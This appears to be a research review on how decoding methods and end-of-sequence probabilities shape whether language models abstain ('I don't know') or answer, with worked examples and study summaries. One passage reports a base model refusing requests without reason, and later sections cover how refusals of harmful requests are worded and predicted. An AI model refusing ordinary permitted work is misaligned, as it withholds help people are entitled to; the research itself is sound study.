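One experiment used artificial data in which the best long sequence had a probability of 0.54 and a wrong one-token sequence had 0.40. Without regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, the token-by-token model correctly learned the long sequence's advantage. With a moderate penalty, it could no longer separate the two once the best long sequence exceeded two tokens. The bias appeared only when the model couldn't fit the data freely, so the token-by-token form didn't cause it alone.

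Sountsov and Sarawagi also tested models that predicted replies in Reddit threads and film dialogue, which are closer to chat than translation is. In 27% of the wrong predictions on Reddit and 21% of those on film dialogue, the model gave the correct reply a higher probability at the first token where the two replies differed, but gave the wrong reply a higher probability overall. In more than 98% of all wrong predictions, the correct reply had a lower probability than the wrong one, so a better search would not have found it.

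These explanations are partly compatible. A shared EOS token can explain why an immediate stop gets too much probability, and label bias explains why later steps can't correct the excess. Label smoothing and the training margin both explain why long outputs get too little probability. The experiment with separate EOS tokens counts against the idea that label bias alone is enough to cause empty outputs. They almost disappeared, even though the model still worked token by token and nothing could follow its EOS tokens. But with the wide beam, its German–English translations were still only 74% as long as the human ones, so some bias towards short outputs remained for the other mechanisms to explain.

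The Transformer's underestimation of EOS is also consistent with this, because a model can assign EOS too little probability where a sentence should end and too much at the first step.

### What a stopping error would do to "I don't know"

In the breakfast example, the model always stopped after "I don't know". Suppose instead that it should stop there 60% of the time and otherwise continue with "but" and a guess. If it gives EOS a probability of only 0.45, sampling will stop there 45% of the time, and greedy search will switch from always stopping to always guessing. If it gives EOS a probability of 0.75, sampling will also be off by 15 points, but greedy search will still always stop.

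Whether the longer reply still counts as an abstention depends on the grading rules. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, defines abstention to include replies that express uncertainty or add caveats. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test on questions about videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure" followed by a definite choice as an answer. The same stopping error could therefore lower a model's abstention rate on *TRAPSBench* and leave it unchanged on *AbstentionBench*.

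*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of hallucination and overconfidence, suggests that at most about a quarter of wrong answers could arise this way. The other 75.3% contained no hedge, so the model never expressed a doubt after which it could have stopped. Some of the hedges presumably came during or after the answer, which would lower the limit. Stopping at every hedge would also prevent right answers, which made up 36% of the hedged answers.

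### Stopping behaviour in instruction-tuned models

Base models are poor at ending a reply, and instruction tuning largely teaches them to do it. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, adjusted Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities with three hand-written rules, without changing its weights. One rule steadily raised the probability of EOS as the reply grew longer. The adjusted model's replies beat those of an instruction-tuned version 24.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the unadjusted model and 10.4% for the model adjusted without the EOS rule.

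Another rule changed the probabilities of 15 tokens at every decoding step. It lowered those of "I", "We" and "Should" to discourage refusals, because the base model used these words to refuse when it had no reason to. Hewitt and colleagues measured the rule's effect on the general quality of replies but did not report a refusal rate.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that tuned models almost always stopped before a limit of 4,000 tokens, while base models reached it in up to 4.3% of runs. But stopping before 4,000 tokens is very weak evidence that a model stops in the right place.

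The most direct recent measurement comes from *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play the therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. DPO greatly lowered the probability of EOS at the point where the reference reply ended. The model's average reply grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and it repeated itself more. SimPO, another preference-training method, shortened replies to 7.9 tokens, so preference training has no fixed effect on stopping. If DPO had the same effect in general chat, it would make a model more likely to continue after "I don't know". Lai and colleagues did not study abstention, and a low EOS probability at the end of one reference reply isn't necessarily an error when longer replies would also be acceptable.

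Studies found that models that describe images can stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) trained captioning models to give EOS less probability, to counter a learned tendency to stop too early. In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), models that wrote medical reports gave EOS little probability near the proper end of the report unless their training specifically included EOS. Giving EOS extra weight in training reduced overlong reports but could make others end too soon.

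Most calibration research on chat models covers answers rather than stopping. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning and chat formatting together added 15.8% to the calibration error of base models. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that label smoothing during instruction tuning reduced such errors on a multiple-choice test. At the usual setting of 0.1, label smoothing should bring back the penalty of about 0.105 per token. This would not affect greedy search, but a rule that compares whole replies would favour a short "I don't know" over a long answer more than before.

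The clearest case of a stopping error interacting with a decoding rule comes from diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a fixed-length reply in any order rather than from left to right. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) traced very short replies to training that used EOS to fill unused positions. One such model, with room for 1,024 tokens, wrote an average of 1.4 tokens per mathematics problem and solved 0.9% of them. When the decoder had to complete the reply in 16 consecutive blocks, the same model averaged 305 tokens and solved 25.7%. Replacing the filler with seven different padding tokens, a remedy similar to separate EOS tokens in translation, raised the score to 34.3%. Kim and colleagues consider the filler harmless in autoregressive models, whose training ignores it, so this fault should not carry over to ordinary chatbots.

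None of these studies measures how well the probability of EOS is calibrated after an abstention. A simple test would be to give an open-weight model many questions, each followed by "I don't know" as the start of the reply, and compare the probability of EOS with how often suitable reference replies end there. Without such data, we can't tell whether chat models stop too rarely or too often at that point.

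Reasoning models offer some indirect evidence that writing more can make abstention less likely. When Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning-token budgets of two such models, larger budgets generally reduced abstention on unanswerable questions. A larger budget both delays stopping and gives the model more text to condition on, so the result can't be attributed to EOS. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) studies rules for cutting reasoning short and uses a grader to detect abstentions, but an external stopping rule is also different from the model's own probability of stopping.

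## How greedy search, beam search and length normalization treat short replies

In the breakfast example, greedy search missed the most probable reply, "I don't know", and a beam of two found it. When the answer is much longer than the abstention, a narrow beam can miss the abstention too. Suppose a model could reply with "I don't know." or with one particular answer. The abstention has 5 tokens, counting the full stop and EOS, and a log-probability of −4.0. The answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −8.0, so the abstention is about 55 times as probable (0.018 against 0.0003). But the abstention's first token, "I", has a probability of only 0.03, while the answer's first token has 0.5.

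### Why narrow searches miss short replies

Greedy search picks the answer's first token, which has probability 0.5, over "I" and never goes back. After "I", the rest of the abstention would have been very likely at each step, since its other four tokens have an average probability of 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the answer's other 19. If every later token has exactly the average probability for its reply, the running log-probabilities are as follows.

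| Tokens so far | "I don't know." | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.51 | −0.69 |
| 5 | −4.00 (complete) | −2.23 |
| 9 | −4.00 | −3.77 |
| 10 | −4.00 | −4.15 |
| 20 | −4.00 | −8.00 (complete) |

The answer scores higher than the abstention for its first nine tokens and drops below it at the tenth, five steps after the abstention ended. To return the abstention, a search must keep it as a candidate until then.

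A beam of two or three may not be enough. At the second step, "I don't" has a probability of about 0.027 and competes with variants of the answer. A variant with a different second token, whose probability is 0.1, has a total probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and ranks higher. A narrow beam can therefore fill with near-copies of one reply. Stahlberg and Byrne note that beam search never compares partial outputs of different lengths, and count this among the main sources of search errors. Here, the beam ranks "I don't", which is nearly finished, against the first two tokens of an answer. That answer has 18 tokens still to come, and each will lower its probability.

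A wide enough beam always keeps the abstention. The candidates at any step are partial replies of the same length and complete replies that are no longer. At most one of them can occur, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and at most 54 of them can be as probable as the abstention. A beam of 54 will therefore always keep it. In general, a beam at least $1/p$ wide always keeps an output with probability $p$, though a much narrower one may also keep it. Many software libraries set complete outputs aside instead of making them compete with longer partial ones. In that case, the abstention only has to stay in the beam until its EOS token.

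This is why wider beams bring short outputs back, as the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) also explains. The best-known symptom is the beam search problem, in which translations get worse as the search improves. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that the best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and that quality fell with wider beams.

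Murray and Chiang found that their Russian–English translations got shorter as the beam widened, from 0.90 times the length of the human translations with a beam of 10 to 0.84 with a beam of 100 and 0.31 with a beam of 1,000. BLEU fell from 24.9 to 23.3 and then to 3.7. The shorter output accounted for nearly all of this drop. When they corrected the model's scores for length, the beam of 1,000 reached a BLEU of more than 25.

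A stock abstention can be much more probable than an empty translation, so a smaller beam may be enough to find it. Still, the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes beams of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient for language models, and a beam of 5 is guaranteed to keep an output only if its probability is at least 0.2.

### Scores corrected for length

Engineers usually deal with the preference for short outputs by changing the score that the search compares. Write $\ell(y) = \log p(y \mid x)$ for the log-probability of an output and $|y|$ for its number of tokens. Basic length normalization divides the first by the second:

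$$s_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{\ell(y)}{|y|}.$$

According to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), which compares such corrections, length normalization was the most widely used because it has no setting to tune.

Google's developers began with the same formula for their translation system, as *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes. They then tried dividing by a power of the length, and finally chose

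$$s_{\text{Google}}(y) = \ell(y) \Big/ \frac{(5+|y|)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}},$$

together with a separate penalty for leaving parts of the source sentence untranslated. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 turns the length correction off, and larger values strengthen it.

Other systems add a fixed reward $\gamma$ for every token, usually called a word reward:

$$s_{\text{reward}}(y) = \ell(y) + \gamma |y|.$$

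The table applies each of these scores to the worked example.

| Score | "I don't know." | Answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −4.00 | −8.00 | Abstention |
| Divided by length | −0.80 | −0.40 | Answer |
| Google's formula, α = 0.2 | −3.61 | −6.01 | Abstention |
| Google's formula, α = 1 | −2.40 | −1.92 | Answer |
| Word reward, γ = 0.6 | −1.00 | 4.00 | Answer |

Dividing by length reverses the order because the abstention has only five tokens over which to average the low log-probability of its first token. A weaker form of length normalization may leave the order unchanged. With Google's formula, the answer ranks above the abstention only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.76, and the developers normally used 0.2.

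With a word reward, the answer wins once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.27. Murray and Chiang learned the value from data, raising it when translations were shorter than the human ones and lowering it when they were longer. Their values ranged from 0.35 to 1.20, depending on the language pair and the beam width, all high enough for the answer to win. A reward fitted to chat replies could be quite different. A single value would also have to suit both questions that need a paragraph and questions that need "I don't know."

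*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* describes a variant that stops adding the reward once the output reaches an expected length, calculated from the length of the source sentence. This works for translation because a sentence and its translation have related lengths, but the length of a question is a poor guide to how long the reply should be.

Reinforcement learning may reduce the need for length correction. On English–French translation, Google's length and coverage terms together raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. After the model was trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded the quality of whole translations, the gain was only about 0.2. The developers suggest that this training had already taught the model to translate the full sentence. Chat models are also trained with reinforcement learning on whole replies, but with different rewards, so it is uncertain whether the result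 carries over.

### What the corrections do when search is thorough

Stahlberg and Byrne tested the effect of dividing a translation's score by its length, using exact search to avoid search errors. Their usual shortcut for exact search does not work with this score, because it can rise as a translation grows. They instead searched for the best translation of each length, up to 1.2 times the source length, and compared these translations. This was so slow that the results cover only 48.3% of the test sentences.

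On those sentences, exact search without normalization gave translations 0.74 times as long as the human ones. With normalization, the ratio was 1.03 and BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4. The ratio of 0.74 is far above the 0.06 for the whole test set, probably because the slow search finished mostly on shorter sentences, for which the most probable translation is less often empty. Ordinary beam search with a width of 10 and no normalization still scored slightly higher, with a BLEU of 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalization corrects the length of the output but does not fix the underlying problem in the model.

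A blunter remedy is a minimum length, which blocks EOS until the output has enough tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, exact search often returned ones only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long. The bias toward short outputs remained, and the search found the next shortest ones. In chat, a minimum of ten tokens would rule out "I don't know." however probable it was, but would still allow a longer abstention. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists minimum length as a setting in its widely used library. Unlike a length-corrected beam score, a minimum length also affects sampling.

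Speech recognition systems have used an EOS threshold, which lets an output end only if the score of EOS exceeds a set multiple of the best other token's score. If the scores were probabilities and the multiple were 1.5, a chat model that gave EOS a probability of 0.5 and "but" 0.4 after "I don't know" could not stop there, because EOS would need more than 0.6. Greedy search without the threshold would stop.

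These remedies can make outputs too long. *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias* (Zhou, Schlüter and Ney, 2020) combined an EOS threshold with division by length. On the harder of its two development sets, where the correct transcriptions averaged 17.8 words, widening the beam from 64 to 5,000 raised the average output from 17.9 words to 19.3 and the word error rate from 7.5% to 15.7%. Without the two corrections, the wider beam cut the average output from 17.5 words to 13.2.

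In one recording, the speaker said only "Glorious London". The narrower beam transcribed this correctly, with a log-probability of −10.55. The wider beam returned a long string of repeated French words with a log-probability of −111.39, making it more than $10^{43}$ times less probable. After division by length, the string scored −3.28 and the correct transcription −3.52, so the string ranked higher. Repetition lowers the log-probability by relatively little per token, so a thorough search with length normalization can find long nonsense, just as a thorough search without it finds empty outputs.

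Zhou and colleagues avoided both faults by changing what the search compares. Their method scores a finished output against the other candidates at the same step and multiplies the result by the estimated probability that the output did not end earlier. The average length stayed at 17.8 words at both beam sizes.

### When a length correction becomes a bias

A decoding rule that chooses the answer over the abstention is not necessarily biased against abstaining. Suppose "I don't know." is the model's only way to abstain in the worked example. The abstention mass is then 0.018, so pure sampling would abstain about once in 55 replies. Greedy search never abstains, and neither does any search in which the length correction puts an answer first, so each has a decoder bias of −0.018. If "I don't know." is the mode, exact search always abstains, with a bias of +0.982. In this case, correcting for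 length brings the output much closer to the model's own abstention rate.

Division by length can also be badly wrong in the other direction. If an abstention has $m$ tokens and probability $p$, an answer with $n$ tokens gets a higher score whenever its own probability is above

$$p^{\,n/m}.$$

Suppose a model gives the five-token reply "I don't know." a probability of 0.6. Under length normalization, a 20-token answer needs a probability of only $0.6^4$, or about 0.13, to beat it. A 100-token answer needs about 1 in 27,000. If a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.2, a beam of 5 keeps both replies and returns the answer, although the model would abstain in at least 60% of samples. The decoder bias is −0.60 or lower. Greedy search would choose the abstention, because each of its tokens must have a probability of at least 0.6.

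Greedy search and length normalization can choose different replies, even though both choose the answer in the first example. Greedy search picks the most probable token at each step, while length normalization ranks whole replies by their average log-probability per token. Full normalization is most likely to suppress an abstention when the abstention is short, the model gives it a high probability, and the competing answers are long and fluent.

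Length matters much less if the model explains why it can't answer. Suppose the abstention in the first example continues after "I don't know." to 20 tokens, the same length as the answer. If the added tokens are as hard to predict as those of the answer, the abstention's log-probability falls to about −10.0, and the answer is more probable. If the explanation is a stock phrase with tokens as predictable as "don't know", the log-probability is about −5.9, and the abstention is more probable. Dividing by length can't change either result because the replies are equally long. So exact search no longer favours the abstention for being short, and normalization no longer penalizes it. Greedy search still misses the abstention if "I" is an unlikely first token.

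### A test on unanswerable questions

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested whether the beam contains an abstention when a model answers a question it should decline. They gave each of three instruction-tuned models a passage and a question about it. The models were Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion).

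The questions came from three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions people wrote about short passages, and the test set had 5,928 answerable and 5,945 unanswerable ones. Natural Questions contains real Google searches. Slobodkin and colleagues made some of these unanswerable by pairing them with similar paragraphs that did not contain the answer. MuSiQue requires the model to combine facts from several paragraphs, and for its unanswerable questions, the paragraphs lack some of those facts.

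A reply counted as an abstention if it matched a phrase on a list that included "unanswerable", "N/A" and "I don't know". The main measure was an F1 score from 0 to 100, which combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It does not measure whether the model's answers were right.

Slobodkin and colleagues widened the beam from 1 to 3, 5 and 7, which barely changed how well the top candidate identified unanswerable questions. They then tried a relaxed rule, which replaced the top candidate with "unanswerable" whenever any candidate in the final beam was an abstention. With this rule, wider beams consistently helped. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD with a beam of 3, F1 was 50.1 with the ordinary rule and 65.4 with the relaxed one. If hardly any abstentions were false alarms, these scores correspond to abstaining on about 33%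 and 49% of the unanswerable questions.

The relaxed rule lost some correct answers because it also replaced answers to questions that the model could answer. Across all models and datasets, the share of answerable questions answered exactly right fell by at most about 8 percentage points compared with ordinary beam search of the same width. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD with a beam of 3, it fell from 79.4% to 77.4%. Widening the beam had already lowered it more, from 89.0% with greedy search to 79.4%.

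One likely reason wider beams didn't bring abstentions to the top, as they did short translations, is that the abstentions weren't much shorter than the answers. Answers to SQuAD questions are often just a name or a date, so "unanswerable" is hardly shorter. Slobodkin and colleagues also don't state what length penalty they used, and full normalization would have weakened any remaining advantage from being shorter. The result is therefore a poor test of what wide beams would do when a short abstention competes with a paragraph-long answer.

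The relaxed rule also doesn't show that ordinary beam search was biased. An abstention can be among the top three candidates and still have such a low probability that pure sampling would almost never produce it. A rule that promotes every such candidate could easily abstain more often than the model's probabilities imply. Checking this would require the candidates' probabilities or a set of pure samples, and the study reports neither.

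Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Slobodkin and colleagues added an instruction to reply "unanswerable" (or "N/A" for MuSiQue) if the passage did not answer the question. The table gives the F1 scores under greedy search, without and with this instruction.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 → 91.5 | 5.7 → 85.6 | 8.2 → 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | 46.3 → 92.3 | 13.8 → 83.9 | 6.8 → 67.3 |
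| OPT-IML | 43.9 → 85.4 | 21.8 → 85.3 | 17.1 → 54.1 |

For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, the hint raised F1 by 46 points, three times the gain from searching a beam of 3 for abstentions. Without the hint, about half of the unanswerable questions had no abstention among the top three candidates. The decoding rule was the same with and without the hint, so the improvement came from a change in the model's probabilities. On answerable questions, however, the hint lowered exact match by an average of 7.1 points.

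The models' internal states contained more information about answerability than their replies did. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's last-layer activations at the first generated token, using 800 examples, to predict whether the question was answerable. Its F1 score was above 75 for every model and dataset, even without the hint. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, the classifier scored 90.4, compared with 46.3 for the model's own replies. A classifier trained on the model's input layer, which has no information about context, scored 39.4. Classifiers trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well.

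A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so Slobodkin and colleagues removed the part of Flan-UL2's internal state that separated answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions, again at the first generated token. With a beam of 3, F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2 under the ordinary rule and from 65.4 to 32.7 under the relaxed one. Abstentions largely disappeared from the lower-ranked candidates too, so the model seems to use this information when it assigns probabilities to replies. The removal wasn't perfectly selective, since exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%.

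The exact-match scores from this experiment are hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. Under the relaxed rule, exact match over all SQuAD questions, where a correct abstention counts as a match, rose only from 60.2% to 60.9%. About half the questions were unanswerable, so abstaining correctly on 49% of them instead of 33% should have raised the total to about 68%. A total of 60.9% implies that the correct abstention rate rose only to about 35%.

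Lost answers cannot explain the difference, because the same table reports an exact match of 87.1% on answerable questions under both rules. But that figure is in doubt, because elsewhere the paper reports 79.4% under the ordinary rule and 77.4% under the relaxed one for the same model, dataset and beam width. Slobodkin and colleagues do not explain either discrepancy. Until someone reruns the experiment, the small rise in exact match is weak evidence against the larger rise in F1.

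### Where beam search is still in use

Most chat systems sample their replies, so how beam search would rank an abstention against an answer doesn't directly affect them. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as suitable for translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, and less suitable for dialogue.

Beam search software is still available, however, and still includes length corrections. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, uses beam search scoring code adapted from Hugging Face, with a default length penalty of 1.0, which divides the score fully by length. A developer who switches on beam search and keeps the default therefore gets the correction that favours the answer in the worked example. If the developer samples instead, the penalty has no effect. The documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's software for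 running models, states that the software ignores all beam search settings when sampling is on.

Translation is still a natural use of beam search. *Salute the Classic* compared beam search with sampling on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to translate German into English. Beam search with a beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU and sampling at a temperature of 0.1 scored 39.2, but the two hardly differed on a measure of meaning. Researchers also use beam search to study models. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) used a beam of 20 to look for text that models had memorized from books.

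Length-normalized scores can also affect systems that sample several replies and then choose among them. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) describes how Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, sampled several candidates and ranked them by perplexity. Perplexity falls as the average log-probability per token rises, so ranking by perplexity is the same as ranking by log-probability divided by length. In the worked example, "I don't know." would appear among 20 samples about 31% of the time. It would then rank below any answer with an average log-probability above −0.8 per token.

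A more recent version of this idea applies beam search to whole reasoning steps. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by sampling several possible next paragraphs, scoring them and continuing from the best. Scoring by perplexity with a beam of 4 barely changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 and lowered that of Llama 3.1 and Mistral by 5.4 and 3.9 points. Scoring with a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps raised the accuracy of all three by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

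Dalal and colleagues explain the losses by noise in the score. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to select a candidate that the score overrates. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score among $n-1$ equally bad candidates exceeds their true quality by roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}.$$

A beam of 4 compares 16 candidates at each step, so a correct candidate has to be better than the others by about $2.3\sigma$ to stay ahead. The study did not measure abstention. By the same reasoning, drawing more candidates would favour whichever kind of reply the score overrates. If the score is perplexity, that could be a fluent wrong answer or a stock phrase for declining.

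Beam search can also help measure a model's uncertainty. The usual method samples several answers and checks how much they agree, but when answers are short, 30% to 50% of the samples are often duplicates. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) instead used beam search candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and got better estimates on six question-answering datasets. For 22.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a beam of ten candidates contained more than 84% of the model's total probability.

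The same list of candidates could bound the abstention mass, which Fadeeva and colleagues did not try to measure. The total probability of the candidates that abstain is a lower bound, and adding the probability that the beam does not cover gives an upper bound. If a beam covers 84% of the probability and its abstentions account for 10%, the abstention mass is between 10% and 26%.

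## How the wording of an abstention and its first token affect the choice

In the breakfast example, greedy search chose "They" over "I" because all four breakfasts began with the same word. If the model instead answered in one word, "Toast", "Eggs", "Porridge" or "Cereal", and gave each breakfast the same probability as before, "Toast" would have a probability of 0.165 and "I" would still have 0.40. Greedy search would then return "I don't know", even though the abstention mass had not changed.

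Greedy search doesn't add up the probabilities of different openings that lead to the same kind of reply, so whether the model answers or abstains depends on how the probability of each is split among different wordings.

### Three cases under greedy search

Suppose a model is asked "Which bird did my neighbour see this morning?" and each possible first token leads only to answers or only to abstentions.

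One model declines to answer with probability 0.6, split evenly among six opening words: "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "There", "Nobody" and "Without". Its only other response is "Robin", with probability 0.4. Greedy search selects "Robin" because each of the other openings has a probability of 0.1, even though most samples from the model would decline.

Another model uses only one phrase to decline, "I don't know", which has a probability of 0.3. It divides the other 0.7 evenly among ten one-word answers, such as "Robin" and "Sparrow". Each answer has a probability of only 0.07, so greedy search produces "I don't know", although the model would name a bird in 70% of samples.

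Suppose the same model instead writes "The robin" and "The sparrow". The ten answers now share the first token "The", which has a probability of 0.7, so greedy search picks it and commits to naming a bird before comparing the birds. The reply it returns has a total probability of 0.07, less than a quarter of the probability of "I don't know".

| Wording | Abstention mass | Best abstaining opening | Best answering opening | Greedy search | Decoder bias |
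|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ways to decline, one answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Answers | −0.6 |
| One way to decline, ten one-word answers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.07 | Declines | +0.7 |
| One way to decline, ten answers starting with "The" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Answers | −0.3 |

Let $\alpha$ be the share of the abstention mass $M$ that lies behind its most probable opening, and $\beta$ the same share for the answers. Greedy search starts an abstention when

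$$M\alpha > (1-M)\beta, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad M > \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Greedy search declines when the abstention mass, the total probability of declining, exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 0.86 with six ways to decline and one answer, 0.09 with ten one-word answers, and 0.5 when those answers all begin with "The". If the abstention mass varied evenly between 0 and 1 over a large set of questions, pure sampling would decline half of them. Greedy search would decline 14% with six ways to decline, 91% with the one-word answers, and 50% when the answers begin with "The".

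The direction of the bias therefore depends on the format of the reply. Decoding favours abstaining when answers are one word long and the model is unsure, but favours answering when the wording of abstentions varies. If the model puts nearly all its answering probability on one bird, $\beta$ is close to 1 with or without "The", so the format of the answers matters little.

Beam search solves only part of the problem. When the answers all start with "The", a beam width of two is enough to find "I don't know", as it was in the breakfast example. But when there are six ways to decline, beam search returns "Robin" however wide the beam is, because it ranks each reply separately and doesn't add up the probabilities of the six that decline.

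### Competition between wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. Researchers often test a model by checking which listed option it gives the highest probability, but the model also assigns probability to strings that aren't listed. One question asks what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but the unlisted answer "bathtub" takes much of the probability, so the wrong option "puddle" may score higher. Ranking by probability therefore favours answers with few paraphrases.

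A stock abstention can have the same advantage, and Holtzman and colleagues note that models often give "I don't know" a high probability. They also suggest that unsure models may produce generic replies because wordings compete, as happened with the ten one-word answers. They expected this competition to cause less trouble when a model writes freely, as long as most of the probability goes to valid replies. That holds for sampling, but greedy search can still choose an answer with a probability of 0.4 over several differently worded abstentions that total 0.6.

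Their remedy scores each option by how much the question raises its probability, dividing its probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". With four sizes of GPT-3, this method came first or tied for first on 63% to 87% of the test sets. But it would be a poor way to choose between answering and abstaining, because it penalizes any reply that fits every question, as a stock abstention does. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.3 after both the bird question and the generic phrase, it scores 1. If "Robin" has a probability of 0.07 after the question and 0.001 after the phrase, it scores 70.

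The evidence that competition causes the errors is weaker than these gains suggest. On a test about causes and effects, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions so that the model always scored the same sentence, preceded by different options. This removes the competition, so if competition caused the errors, ranking by plain probability should have become more accurate. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed questions were phrased less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

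Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition can't change the choice when the probability left for all other strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if every other string meant "puddle", its total would be only 0.45.

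When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition among wordings could have affected at most 5% of the choices of instruction-tuned models. Reducing this competition did not reliably improve accuracy. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, although they then gave those options the least probability. The correction from Holtzman and colleagues generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models.

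The 5% figure comes from prompts that listed the permitted answers, and an ordinary chat has no such list. A similar bound still applies to first tokens. Splitting can reverse the choice only when the most likely first token has a probability below 0.5. Above that, all the other first tokens together are less likely, so greedy search gives the kind of reply that the model gives most often.

This may also help explain why the prompt had such a large effect in the experiments by Slobodkin and colleagues. Their instruction to reply "unanswerable" invited the models to abstain and also gave them the wording. Some of the gain could have come from concentrating probability that was already spread across different abstentions on one opening, but we can't tell how much without the models' probabilities.

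### How uniform abstentions are

Refusals of harmful requests tend to start with the same few tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists a small set of these first tokens for each model family and adds up their probabilities to estimate how likely a refusal is. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the set contains only "I". *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for generating and analysing dialogues, reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", which averaged 0.26.

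That pattern resembles the model with one fixed abstention and ten one-word answers, so greedy search would favour refusing. However, 0.26 is an average over many requests, and the leading token may have had a much higher probability on any one of them. When "I" has a probability of 0.95, almost every decoding rule produces a refusal. Competition between openings would matter mostly on borderline requests, which these averages don't show.

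In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) counted the openings of refusals under greedy search. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and 87 of those refusals started with "I'm sorry, but I". Its wording varied more on a wider range of prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. Across all three datasets, 225 of its 1,107 refusals did not match a list of known openings. Most of these started with an acknowledgement, such as "I understand you're looking for", or an objection to the request. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 28 of 1,110 refusals did not match the list.

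Abstentions for lack of knowledge can be just as formulaic. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about events after its knowledge cutoff, and nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It declined none of the questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of those wrong. The stock phrase therefore covered only one reason for not knowing, that the event was too recent, and the date in the question usually made that clear.

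Unanswerable questions probably produce more varied abstentions. The grading instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* accept "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't answer", as well as replies that state an assumption or point out a flaw in the question. A reply that points out a false premise starts with a different word than one that points out a missing number. Greedy search would therefore favour answering when the model is unsure which objection to raise and has one obvious answer. Testing this would require the probabilities of all the abstaining openings on each question. Counting the wordings that a model uses across questions would not be enough.

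### Predicting an abstention from the first token or earlier

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, tried to predict what kind of reply a model would give from the probabilities of its first token. They collected about 3,000 chats that ended in a harmful request, a thank-you, a greeting or an ordinary request. They recorded the first-token probabilities for each chat, then classified the chat by the three others with the most similar probabilities. This method was 99.4% to 99.8% accurate on five open-weight models. It was 97.4% accurate on GPT-4o and 97.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which only the 20 highest probabilities were available.

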